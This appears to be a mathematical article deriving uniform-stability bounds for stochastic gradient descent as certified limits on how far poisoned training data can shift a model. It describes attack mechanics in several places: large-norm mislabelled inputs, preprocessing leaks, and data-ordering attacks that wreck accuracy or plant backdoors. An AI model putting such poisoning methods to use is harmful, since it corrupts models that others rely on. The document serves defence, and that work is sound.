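# Uniform stability of stochastic gradient descent as a bound on the effect of poisoned training data

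## Stochastic gradient descent, poisoned data and uniform stability

Uniform stability measures how strongly a trained model depends on any one of its training examples. It is the largest change in loss, at any test point, that replacing one training example with another can cause. Learning theorists introduced it in the early 2000s to explain why models perform well on data outside the training set. It is also useful in security, because someone who plants a harmful example in a training set makes one such replacement, and a limit that holds for all replacements holds for that one too. Whether the limit is small enough to be useful depends on how the model learns. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method behind most of modern machine learning, the limit can be derived mathematically as long as the loss function is well behaved. For deep networks, the same kind of calculation gives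 limits so large that they are almost uninformative.

Such attacks are called data poisoning. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to want a guarantee against them. Developers train on more public data than anyone can check, and most defences stop only the attacks they were designed for. The only thing a stability bound requires us to know about the attack is how many examples the attacker controls.

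### The training procedure

A model has a vector of parameters $w$. The loss $\ell(w; z)$ measures how badly the model with those parameters does on an example $z$, which usually consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$. Training tries to lower the average loss over $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$. SGD does this in $T$ small steps. At step $t$ it takes one example, the one with index $i_t$, computes the gradient of its loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

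$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla \ell(w_t; z_{i_t})$$

The factor $\alpha_t$ is the step size, written $\alpha$ when it is constant. In practice, each step usually averages the gradients of a small batch of $B$ examples, so each example has a weight of only $1/B$ in the update.

The indices are usually picked in one of two ways. Sampling with replacement draws $i_t$ uniformly from all $n$ indices at every step. Shuffled passes put the examples in a random order once and cycle through them repeatedly in that order. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, note that shuffling is common in practice. The choice matters a little for poisoning. A shuffled run uses every example, including the attacker's, exactly once per pass. A run of $n$ steps with replacement uses each example once on average, but it has about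 a 37% chance of missing any given example, and it may also use that example three or four times.

### Poisoning as replacement

Suppose an attacker replaces $k$ examples in a clean dataset $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ with examples of their choice. The poisoned dataset $S'$ has the same length and matches $S$ in the other $n-k$ positions. This setup covers the familiar attacks. A label flip changes an example's label but keeps its input. A backdoor attack adds a trigger pattern to some inputs, typically with a label the attacker chooses, so that the trained model behaves normally except when the trigger is present. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish attacks by whether they aim to do general damage, cause errors on particular inputs, or plant a hidden trigger. The goal doesn't affect a stability bound, because each attack is just a particular choice of replacement examples.

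A worst-case bound on how far one replaced record can move the parameters, multiplied by $k$, gives a bound for $k$ replacements. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) treats $k$ changes as a chain of single changes, with a sequence of intermediate datasets leading from the clean one to the poisoned one. The paper uses differential privacy, a guarantee that one record barely alters the probabilities of the possible outputs, and the effects of the single changes multiply. When the same chain is applied to distances between parameter vectors, the effects add, because the triangle inequality makes the total distance at most the sum of the distances for the single changes.

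Replacement is a slightly artificial model, because an attacker who uploads web pages or submits forms usually adds examples and overwrites nothing. The trouble with additions is that the two datasets then have different lengths, and two training runs on them fall out of step. The privacy literature has a neat way around this. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) introduces a null example whose gradient is zero for every $w$. Let the clean dataset consist of $n-k$ genuine examples and $k$ such dummies, and let the attacker overwrite the dummies. Both datasets now have length $n$. Whenever the clean run reaches a dummy, its parameters stay where they are, so with shuffled passes and a constant step size the clean run is exactly ordinary training on the $n-k$ genuine examples. (With a decaying step size the match is only approximate, because the idle steps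 use up part of the schedule.)

Insertion is also a weaker attack than replacement. Suppose every gradient has length at most 1. Replacing an example can turn a gradient of $+1$ into $-1$, a change of 2, whereas replacing a dummy can change the gradient by at most 1. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) accordingly describes the replace-one comparison as twice as strong. A bound for replacement therefore also holds for insertion, but is looser than necessary.

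### Two definitions of stability

Write $A(S)$ for the parameters that training produces from $S$, and $S \simeq S'$ for two datasets of equal size that differ in a single example. The uniform stability of the training algorithm $A$ is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stab}} = \sup_{S \simeq S',\, z} \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S); z) - \ell(A(S'); z)\big]$$

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's own random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the supremum (the largest value, in effect) runs over all datasets, all single replacements and all test points $z$. Uniform argument stability takes the same worst case over datasets but measures the parameters themselves:

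$$\sup_{S \simeq S'} \mathbb{E}\,\|A(S) - A(S')\|$$

The "argument" in uniform argument stability is $w$, the argument of the loss function. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in parameter space, then $L$ times the uniform argument stability is an upper bound on the uniform stability. A bound on uniform stability does not in turn bound uniform argument stability, because two parameter vectors can be far apart and still give the same loss everywhere, for instance when the parameters of a linear model differ only in a direction orthogonal to every input.

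The loss version is older. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) introduced it in *Stability and Generalization*, building on work from the 1970s about the effect of leaving out one training point. They defined it for removing an example, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) still does, and showed that the bound for replacing an example is at most twice the bound for removing one. They also assumed a deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of its data. Because SGD is random and depends on order, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, put the expectation into the definition and analysed the training procedure step by step, for both ways of picking examples. They wanted to explain why networks that go through their training data many times still do well on new data, and they used uniform stability because it limits the expected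 gap between training loss and test loss. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) named the parameter version in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, point out that it was already implicit in the earlier proofs.

None of this history is about attackers, and generalization alone doesn't require a worst-case measure. Bousquet and Elisseeff also define a weaker notion, hypothesis stability, which averages the change in loss over randomly drawn training sets and test points. This average can't bound the effect of poisoning, because a learner could have excellent hypothesis stability and still fail badly when trained on one record that would never be drawn by chance. Uniform stability would account for this failure because it takes the supremum over all possible clean datasets,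 inserted examples and test inputs. It also doesn't assume that the data come from a fixed distribution, an assumption that poisoned data violate by design.

Not every definition of uniform stability covers poisoned data. Liu and colleagues replace an example with an independent copy, drawn from the same distribution, and require the bound to hold with probability one. This excludes any example the distribution cannot produce, which an attacker might submit. Bassily and colleagues take the supremum over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, which is the form needed here. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) consider poisoning but are still interested in generalization, so they measure the effect of swapping an honest example while the poisoned ones stay in place, rather than the effect of the poisoned ones.

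Because the expectation is inside the supremum, the attacker must choose the poison before the random order is drawn. This resembles the attacker in Ma and colleagues, who knows the whole training set and the algorithm but not the outcome of its random draws. Sosnin and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who also knows the initial parameters and the order of the data. A bound on the average over orders does not protect against an attacker who can wait for a bad order, so covering that case requires a bound that holds for every order.

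This is why most of the calculations that follow concern drift, the Euclidean distance between the final parameters of the clean and poisoned runs when both start from the same point and use the same order of examples. Sharing the order also removes an ambiguity in uniform argument stability. The expected distance depends on how the runs are paired, since two runs on identical data with different shuffles generally end in different places, whereas the expected difference in loss depends only on each run's average loss. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) makes the pairing explicit by using the same random variable in both runs.

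### Four properties of the loss

Bounds on drift use a few constants that describe the loss as a function of the parameters. The condition that defines each constant must hold for every example $z$, including the attacker's.

The gradient bound $L$ is a number that no single example's gradient norm exceeds:

$$\|\nabla \ell(w; z)\| \le L \quad \text{for all } w$$

It follows that $|\ell(u; z) - \ell(v; z)| \le L\|u - v\|$, so the loss is $L$-Lipschitz. For a given step size, $L$ limits how far one poisoned example can move the parameters in one step.

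Smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move:

$$\|\nabla \ell(u; z) - \nabla \ell(v; z)\| \le \beta \|u - v\|$$

The constant $\beta$ matters at the steps where both runs process the same clean example. Once the runs' parameters differ, that example gives them slightly different gradients, and $\beta$ limits how much those gradients can differ.

A loss is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes:

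$$\ell(u; z) \ge \ell(v; z) + \langle \nabla \ell(v; z), u - v \rangle$$

Strong convexity $\gamma$ also requires the graph to rise above each tangent plane at least as fast as a parabola, which adds the term $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|u - v\|^2$ to the right-hand side. Few losses have this property by themselves, so trainers usually obtain it through weight decay, a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ that pulls the parameters towards zero. Adding this penalty to a convex loss gives $\gamma = \lambda$.

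For a loss with second derivatives, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are bounds on curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature in each direction. Every curvature lies between 0 and $\beta$ if the loss is convex, and between $\gamma$ and $\beta$ if it is strongly convex.

### The trivial bound, and when a bound is vacuous

The gradient bound is enough for a first estimate. One update moves the parameters by at most $\alpha_t L$, as Hardt and colleagues observe. After $T$ updates the clean run is therefore no further than $L \sum_t \alpha_t$ from its starting point, and the same goes for the poisoned run. They started at the same point, so

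$$\text{drift} \le 2L \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t$$

The estimate requires neither convexity nor smoothness, but it does not depend on $k$ or $n$. It would still hold if the attacker had replaced the entire dataset, so it gives the same bound for one poisoned example as for fifty thousand.

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than one that holds for any training run. The trivial bound is one such baseline. If the trainer confines the parameters to a ball of radius $R$, another is the diameter $2R$, since no two points in the ball are further apart. For a bound on the change in loss, the baseline is the full range of the loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, for example, a bound of 1 on how much poisoning changes them is vacuous. Vacuous bounds are still correct, and they appear in serious research. Bassily and colleagues study nonsmooth convex losses on a ball of radius 1, with $L = 1$. For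 one shuffled pass with the standard step size $1/\sqrt{n}$, their bound on the drift is $2 + 4/\sqrt{n}$, just above the diameter of 2.

### A running example

Logistic regression is a good test case because all the constants are easy to find. The model is a linear classifier for two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. It computes a score $\langle w, x \rangle$ and converts it into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The loss on one example is

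$$\ell(w; (x, y)) = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y \langle w, x \rangle}\big)$$

Suppose there are $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and the trainer rescales every input so that $\|x\| \le 1$. Let $p$ be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The gradient of the loss is $-y\,p\,x$, whose norm is at most $p \le 1$, so $L = 1$. The Hessian is $p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$, and $p(1-p)$ has a maximum of $1/4$ at $p = 1/2$, so $\beta = 1/4$. Wu and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ for the same model, which is valid but four times looser than necessary.

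The loss is convex, since $p(1-p)$ is never negative. It is not strongly convex, because the curvature approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, and is zero in directions perpendicular to $x$. So $\gamma = 0$ unless the trainer adds weight decay, which the basic version of the example omits. Weight decay also changes the other constants. Wu and colleagues show that $L$ becomes $1 + \lambda R$ when the parameters stay within a ball of radius $R$, because the penalty adds its own gradient, and that $\beta$ grows by $\lambda$.

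The step size is constant at $\alpha = 0.1$, and each step uses one example. A single pass takes 50,000 steps, so the step sizes add up to 5,000 and the trivial bound on the drift is 10,000. Ten passes raise the bound to 100,000. Inputs have norm at most 1, so a drift of $d$ can shift a score by as much as $d$. A score of 5 already corresponds to a probability of 99.3%, so even the single-pass bound is too large to rule out any drift of interest.

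The trivial bound of 10,000 also seems too large for a single poisoned example. In one shuffled pass, the two runs are identical until they reach that example, and the step that uses it separates them by at most $2\alpha L = 0.2$. Every later step uses the same clean example in both runs. The bound reaches 10,000 only because it allows each of those later steps to separate the runs by as much as the poisoned step can.

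## Checking the conditions when an attacker supplies the data

The limit of 0.2 on the separation at the poisoned step holds only if the attacker's example also satisfies the gradient bound $L = 1$. A drift bound also requires that the later steps, which use the same clean example in both runs, do not push the runs further apart. Trainers often estimate constants such as $L$ and $\beta$ from their data, but an attacker who supplies part of the data can change those estimates.

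### Bounding the attacker's gradient

The gradient of the logistic loss has norm $p\|x\|$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label that was not supplied. An attacker who submits a mislabelled input of norm 100 can therefore produce a gradient of norm close to 100, and with step size $\alpha = 0.1$ a single step then moves the parameters by almost 10. The gradient grows with the norm of the input, so if the features have no limit, $L$ is infinite and the stability argument gives no bound, even if every clean input has norm below 1.

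Rescaling, which the running example already assumes, is the most thorough remedy. It multiplies each input by $\min(1, 1/\|x\|)$, which keeps $L = 1$ and $\beta = 1/4$ whatever the attacker submits. It also works for more than two classes. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) shows that multi-class logistic regression with a bias term for each class has $L = \sqrt{2(r^2+1)}$ and $\beta = (r^2+1)/2$ when inputs have norm at most $r$, so $r = 1$ gives $L = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. The drawback is that rescaling makes inputs in the same direction identical if their norms are all at least 1.

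Gradient clipping leaves the inputs alone and shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $C$:

$$\text{clip}(g) = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right)$$

If the trainer clips each example's gradient to norm at most $C$ before averaging the batch, then $L = C$ for any model, including models whose gradients nobody can bound by hand. Clipping only the average, which is common in deep learning, protects much less. A huge poisoned gradient can dominate the average and let the attacker choose the direction of the whole update, which can have length up to $\alpha C$. With per-example clipping, the poisoned example contributes at most $\alpha C/B$ to the update.

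A lower clipping threshold gives a smaller bound, as Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) observed in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* when computing stability bounds for classifiers trained on top of language models. But a low threshold can also prevent the model from fitting the training data well. In *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020) constructed a logistic regression problem with $L = 1$ in which clipping below $1/4$ keeps the training loss a constant amount above the optimum, however large the dataset size $n$. Without clipping, the gap shrinks like $1/n$.

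Rejecting inputs with norm above 1 gives the same constants as rescaling, and it does little harm if clean inputs rarely exceed the limit. The limit should be a fixed number, because under a rule such as "drop the longest 1%", the attacker's long inputs take up places in that 1% and so change which clean examples are kept. A zero-gradient dummy should replace each rejected example to keep the two runs aligned. Testing the input is also safer than testing the gradient. Dropping examples with exceptionally large gradients, which Hardt and colleagues mention, does bound $L$. But when two runs have almost equal parameters, their gradients on the same example can fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and then one run takes a full step while the other takes none.

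### What the poison does not have to satisfy

The loss on the poisoned example must have a bounded gradient but need not be smooth or convex, because the limit of $2\alpha L$ on the separation at a poisoned step depends only on the lengths of the two gradients. At a step where both runs use the same clean example, the bound relies on the update being non-expansive, which means it never moves two parameter vectors further apart. By a standard result of convex optimization, updates on a convex, $\beta$-smooth loss are non-expansive when $\alpha \le 2/\beta$. This $\beta$ only has to cover the clean examples that the two runs share.

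Suppose the clean inputs have norm at most 1 and the attacker submits one of norm 100. The curvature of the logistic loss grows with the square of the input's norm, so the poisoned example has $\beta = 100^2/4 = 2{,}500$. If it had to satisfy the condition too, the step size could be no larger than 0.0008. The clean examples have $\beta = 1/4$ and allow step sizes up to 8. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and clipping at $C = 1$, the poisoned example separates the runs by at most 0.2 each time it appears, regardless of its curvature. Without clipping, the separation could reach 10.1. A trainer who computed $\beta$ from the input with the largest norm would conclude that the step size was 125 times too large, and the attacker could increase that factor without limit by submitting a larger input.

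With $k$ poisoned examples, this shortcut requires comparing the clean run directly with the fully poisoned one. Ma and colleagues instead replace one example at a time, so neighbouring datasets partway along their chain share the poisoned examples already inserted, and the updates on those examples would also have to be non-expansive. The direct comparison gives the same total, $2\alpha L$ for each use of a poisoned example, without that requirement.

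The trainer needs a limit on the size of the clean inputs. Some data has a natural limit, such as pixel values, which have a fixed range. Otherwise the trainer has to rescale or reject inputs that exceed a chosen limit. Because the trainer can't tell which inputs are clean, it has to apply the limit to all of them, so the loss is smooth on the poisoned examples as well.

### When clipping breaks convexity

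Since nobody knows which examples are poisoned, the trainer has to clip the gradients of the clean ones too. This can make their updates expansive. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* (2024) gives a two-dimensional counterexample, which a simple loss function can reproduce:

$$\ell(w) = \tfrac{1}{10}(w_1 + 3w_2)^2 + w_1$$

This loss is convex with $\beta = 2$, so its updates are non-expansive up to a step size of 1. Suppose the step size is 1 and the two runs are at $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$, where the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1.8, 2.4)$. One step takes the runs to $(-1, 0)$ and $(2.2, -2.4)$, which are still exactly 4 apart. Clipping at $C = 1$ leaves the first gradient unchanged but shortens the second, which has length 3, to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The runs then move to $(-1, 0)$ and $(3.4, -0.8)$, and the distance between them grows to about 4.47.

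Without clipping, the run on the right moves left faster than the other and catches up. Its gradient is long mainly because of the vertical component, but clipping shrinks both components, and the run falls behind. A smaller step size doesn't help. The gradients of a convex function always satisfy

$$\langle \nabla \ell(u) - \nabla \ell(v),\, u - v \rangle \ge 0$$

The left-hand side is $-1.6$ for the clipped gradients at these two points, so no convex function has these gradients, and the runs move apart at every positive step size.

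Generalized linear models avoid this problem. Their loss on an example is a convex function $f$ of the score $s = \langle w, x \rangle$, so its gradient, $f'(s)\,x$, is always a multiple of $x$. Song and colleagues showed that clipping only caps the slope $f'(s)$ at $\pm C/\|x\|$. The slope of a convex function never decreases as $s$ increases, and capping preserves this, so the capped slope is the slope of another convex function. This function equals $f$ where the cap has no effect and continues as a straight line on either side, like the Huber loss that statisticians use to limit the effect of outliers. Capping also never makes the slope change faster, so $\beta$ does not increase and the same step sizes remain safe.

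Logistic regression belongs to this family. For an input of norm 1 and $C = 0.5$, the clipped loss is the usual logistic loss when the model classifies the example correctly, and linear when it doesn't. Clipping lowers $L$ from 1 to 0.5 and leaves $\beta$ at $1/4$.

The trainer must clip the gradient of the data loss before adding the weight decay term $\lambda w$. If it clipped the sum instead, the clipped vector would combine a multiple of $x$ with a multiple of $w$, and the argument about slopes would no longer apply. Strong convexity would also fail, because the gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit as the parameters move away from the minimum, and clipped gradients are bounded. *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (2024) adds weight decay after clipping in a convex substitute for a small neural network, and the loss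 there remains smooth and strongly convex.

The argument does not carry over to three or more classes. Song and colleagues proved that the clipped gradients of softmax regression, the usual multi-class form of logistic regression, are not the gradients of any single function once clipping takes effect. Clipping each class separately doesn't fix this. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State* contains a conflicting proposition that clipping preserves smoothness and strong convexity for any number of classes. The proposition appears to be wrong beyond two classes, because with three there are nearby parameter vectors whose clipped gradients violate the inequality above. For softmax regression it is safer to rescale the inputs, which bounds $L$ without clipping.

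A trainer who still wants to clip can count the clipped steps. Clipping never increases the difference between two gradients, so a clipped step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1 + \alpha\beta$. For softmax regression with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound compounds to a factor of 2.6 after ten clipped steps and almost 14,000 after a hundred. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails* similarly uses a training procedure that counts the clipped steps and halts if there are too many.

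### How poison can affect the clean steps

The calculation so far assumes that a poisoned example affects training only through its own gradient, at the steps that use it. Wu and colleagues require the algorithm's random choices to be independent of the data values. Both runs must also use the same preprocessing of clean examples, the same step sizes and the same number of steps. Ordinary training pipelines often violate these conditions. When they do, the runs can differ at every step, and in the worst case only the trivial bound remains.

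Feature scaling often lets one poisoned record change the other rows. Suppose the trainer divides all inputs by the largest norm in the dataset, which is 1 for the clean data. A single poisoned input of norm 100 then shrinks every clean input a hundredfold, so the clean and poisoned runs use different inputs at all 50,000 steps of a pass. Standardizing by the mean and standard deviation has the same flaw, since one outlier can shift both. The trainer can test for this by replacing one record with an extreme one, repeating the preprocessing and checking whether any other row changes. Taking the scaling constants from trusted data, or scaling each example separately, avoids the problem. Using medians reduces the change in each row, but small changes at every step can add up to more than a large change at one step.

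Batch normalization causes a similar leak inside a neural network. It rescales each example's activations by the mean and variance of the current batch, so each example's gradient depends on the rest of the batch, and a poisoned example alters the gradients of the $B - 1$ clean examples processed with it. Clipping each gradient limits its length but doesn't remove this influence. Layer normalization avoids the problem because it normalizes each example using only that example's activations. Batch normalization is also safe if the trainer freezes its statistics at values from trusted data.

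Tuning is easier to overlook because it happens outside the training run. A trainer who tries several step sizes might pick 0.1 with clean data and 0.03 with poisoned data, and the runs then differ from the first step. Early stopping can also change the number of steps. If the poison makes the validation loss rise sooner, the poisoned run may stop after three passes and the clean run after ten. A clean validation set doesn't solve either problem, because the models being evaluated have already been trained on the poison. The trainer has to fix the settings and the number of passes in advance, or choose them in a separate experiment where the training data are trusted too. Repeating the selection with a few records replaced can show that the choice depends on the data, but an unchanged result doesn't rule out that other replacements would change it.

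Finally, the attacker may control the order of the examples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, damaged models this way using only genuine data. Their attacker doesn't need access to the model. During the first pass, the attacker trains a small substitute model on the same data stream, then ranks the examples by their loss under the substitute and rebuilds the batches, for instance from lowest loss to highest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the best test accuracy fell from 90.5% to between 26% and 31%. The models reached that accuracy in the first pass, before the reordering began, and afterwards did little better than guessing. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered accuracy by about 11 to 12 percentage points. The researchers also planted backdoors by selecting genuine examples whose gradients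 resembled those of poisoned ones. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker had access to the model and 68% without it, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning.

In these attacks $k = 0$, so a drift bound that assumes a common order would be zero, even though the resulting models are very different. Even a bound that holds for every order doesn't cover an attacker who changes the order. Swapping two examples makes two steps per pass differ, which increases the bound as much as two replacements would, and a complete reordering leaves only the trivial bound.

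Shumailov and colleagues note that the attack code could be in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that samples the data. Counting how often each example appears may not detect the attack, because two of its four variants use every example exactly once per pass. A better check is for the training program to draw the order from a secret seed and compare a hash of each arriving example with the expected one. Some pipelines have a similar weakness even without an intruder. If a trainer sorts texts by length for efficient batching, the length of one poisoned text can shift many others by one place. Assigning positions by index, regardless of content, prevents this.

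## Computing the drift for smooth convex losses

Only the poisoned steps can widen the gap between the two runs if a training pipeline meets these conditions and also has a smooth, convex loss and a moderate step size. The drift is then at most the sum of the separations at those steps. In the running example, this lowers the bound for one poisoned example and one pass from 10,000 to 0.2.

### Why clean examples do not separate the runs

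Let $G(w) = w - \alpha \nabla \ell(w)$ be the update on a clean example, and suppose the two runs are at $u$ and $v$. Write $g = \nabla \ell(u) - \nabla \ell(v)$ for the difference between their gradients. Expanding the square gives

$$\|G(u) - G(v)\|^2 = \|u - v\|^2 - 2\alpha \langle g, u - v \rangle + \alpha^2 \|g\|^2$$

The middle term brings the runs together, because the inner product is never negative for a convex loss. The last term pushes them apart, because a long step can overshoot. To show that the middle term wins, Hardt and colleagues use a property called co-coercivity, which holds when a convex loss is also $\beta$-smooth:

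$$\langle g, u - v \rangle \ge \frac{1}{\beta} \|g\|^2$$

To prove this inequality, let $h(w) = \ell(w) - \langle \nabla \ell(v), w \rangle$. Like $\ell$, $h$ is convex and $\beta$-smooth, and its gradient is zero at $v$, so its minimum is there. Its gradient at $u$ is $g$. A gradient step of size $1/\beta$ lowers any $\beta$-smooth function by at least the squared gradient norm divided by $2\beta$. A step from $u$ cannot take $h$ below its minimum, so $h(u) - h(v) \ge \|g\|^2 / 2\beta$. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives a second inequality of the same form, and adding the two gives co-coercivity.

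Substituting it into the expansion leaves

$$\|G(u) - G(v)\|^2 \le \|u - v\|^2 - \alpha\left(\frac{2}{\beta} - \alpha\right)\|g\|^2$$

If $\alpha \le 2/\beta$, the amount subtracted is at least zero, and the update is non-expansive.

A one-dimensional quadratic shows what happens above the limit. The loss $\ell(w) = w^2/8$ has curvature $1/4$ everywhere, the largest curvature in the running example. One step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \alpha/4$, so it multiplies the distance between two runs by $|1 - \alpha/4|$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the distance shrinks by 2.5% per step, and with $\alpha = 4$ both runs reach the minimum in one step. At $\alpha = 8$, which is $2/\beta$, each step flips the sign of $w$ in both runs, and the distance stays the same. At $\alpha = 12$ the factor is $-2$, so ten steps multiply the distance by 1,024, and a separation of 0.2 grows to more than 200.

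The limit barely restricts the trainer, since on this quadratic a step size above 8 also drives both runs away from the minimum. *Random Reshuffling for Smooth Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that SGD with a new random order in each pass converges on smooth convex losses for any step size below $2/\beta$, the same limit. The running example's step size of 0.1 is 80 times smaller than this limit.

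Some trainers also project the parameters onto a ball or another convex set after each step. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so the bounds below hold with or without it.

### Adding up the poisoned steps

Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between the runs before step $t$, with $\delta_1 = 0$ because they start at the same point. Hardt and colleagues track this distance with a growth recursion:

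$$\delta_{t+1} \le \begin{cases} \delta_t & \text{if step } t \text{ uses a shared example} \\ \delta_t + 2\alpha_t L & \text{if step } t \text{ uses a replaced example} \end{cases}$$

The upper line is non-expansiveness. The lower line follows from the triangle inequality, since each run moves by at most $\alpha_t L$ and in the worst case they move in opposite directions. Applying the recursion from the first step to the last gives

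$$\text{drift} \le 2L \sum_{t \in P} \alpha_t$$

where $P$ is the set of steps that use a poisoned example. This inequality holds for any number of poisoned examples and any order of the data, as long as both runs use the same order.

To get a bound on the average over random orders, it is enough to know how likely each step is to be in $P$. With $k$ poisoned examples among $n$, the probability is $k/n$. That is obvious for sampling with replacement. It is also true for a random shuffle, where each example is equally likely to occupy any position. The steps of a shuffled run are not independent of one another, but the expectation of a sum doesn't depend on that. Therefore

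$$\mathbb{E}[\text{drift}] \le \frac{2Lk}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t$$

For $k = 1$, this is the bound on parameter distance in the convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues. Multiplying it by $L$ turns it into a bound on uniform stability:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{stab}} \le \frac{2L^2}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t$$

Clipping gradients at 0.5 halves only the factor of $L$ that limits movement during training. The other factor comes from the test loss, which in the running example is still the ordinary logistic loss with $L = 1$, so the product is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

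The new bound on the expected drift is the trivial bound multiplied by $k/n$, the fraction of the data that the attacker controls. If the attacker controls the whole dataset, the two bounds are equal.

### Shuffled passes and mini-batches

With shuffled passes, the number of poisoned steps is fixed at $k$ per pass, so after $E$ passes at a constant step size

$$\text{drift} \le 2L\alpha E k$$

with certainty. A run that samples with replacement satisfies this bound only on average. Wu and colleagues proved the certain version for $k = 1$, in order to work out how much noise would hide one person's record in a published model. As they note, the trainer may draw a new shuffle for every pass, since the argument works for any fixed order.

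Mini-batches reduce the bound further. An update on a batch of $B$ examples is the average of the $B$ updates that the examples would produce separately. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the runs after the step is at most the average of the corresponding $B$ distances. A clean example contributes at most $\delta_t$ to that average and a poisoned one at most $\delta_t + 2\alpha L$. If $m$ examples in the batch are poisoned, the distance therefore grows by at most $2\alpha L m / B$. It makes no difference whether the poisoned examples fall into one batch or many, because their contributions add up to the same total:

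$$\text{drift} \le \frac{2L\alpha E k}{B}$$

In the running example, one pass with $B = 1$ gives 0.2 per poisoned example, and ten passes with $B = 100$ give 0.02.

| Poisoned examples | One pass, $B = 1$ | Ten passes, $B = 1$ | Ten passes, $B = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 500 (1%) | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50,000 (all) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

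These bounds are useful for a handful of poisoned examples, but much less useful for a fixed percentage. A drift of 10 could change a score of 5 to $-5$, so with 1% of the data poisoned, even the bound in the last column does not rule out the reversal of a confident prediction.

Larger batches help only because the run takes fewer steps. Ten passes with $B = 100$ take 5,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for single examples, so the parameters have less opportunity to move in any direction. Trainers often increase the step size in proportion to the batch size to make up for the smaller number of steps, which cancels the gain. Here it would also invalidate the guarantee, since $\alpha$ would rise from 0.1 to 10, above the limit of 8.

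With a decaying step size, the bound that holds with certainty depends on where the poisoned example comes in the training order. One schedule that Wu and colleagues analyse is $\alpha_t = 2/(\beta(t + \sqrt{n}))$. In the running example with $B = 1$, the step size starts near 0.036 and falls to about 0.00016 by the end of the first pass. After ten passes, the bound is 0.072 if the poisoned example comes first in every pass and 0.0009 if it comes last. The average over random orders is 0.0025. A guarantee for every order has to use 0.072, which is almost 30 times the average.

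All of this assumes exact arithmetic. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, found that rounding every update to a grid can make a step expansive even when the loss is smooth and convex. Suppose the grid has spacing 1. One run is at $(0, 0)$, where the gradient is zero, and the other is at $(5, 0)$. For a suitable quadratic loss, the exact step takes the second run to $(4.6, 1.36)$, which is closer to the first. Rounding then moves it to $(5, 1)$, which increases the distance between the runs from 5 to about 5.1.

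In one dimension this cannot happen, and Shin and Park show that the worst-case change in loss still grows in proportion to $T/n$. In two or more dimensions it can grow like $T^2/n$. In full-batch training, where every step uses all $n$ examples, one replaced example can push the average gradient across a rounding threshold at every step, so the effect increases with $T$ and does not shrink as $n$ grows.

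How much rounding adds to the drift depends on the precision. For a model with 100 parameters, all smaller than 2 in absolute value, rounding the stored parameters to single precision could add 0.06 over 50,000 steps in the worst case, which is noticeable next to a bound of 0.2. In double precision, the figure is about $10^{-10}$.

### What happens as the dataset grows

After one pass at a constant step size, the bound is $2\alpha L k$, which does not contain $n$. A larger dataset makes any given step less likely to use the poisoned example, but a pass over it has proportionally more steps. One poisoned example among five million therefore has the same bound as one among 50,000. If the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, the bound increases with $n$, because $k$ does.

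This changes if the step size shrinks with $n$. A step size of $1/\sqrt{n}$, fixed throughout training, which Wu and colleagues call typical, gives a bound of $2LEk/\sqrt{n}$ after $E$ passes. For a given drift bound and number of passes, the number of poisoned examples allowed then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the allowed fraction of the dataset falls. To keep the bound below 1 after one pass in the running example, the attacker may control at most 111 of 50,000 examples, or 0.22%. With five million examples, the limit is 1,118, or 0.022%.

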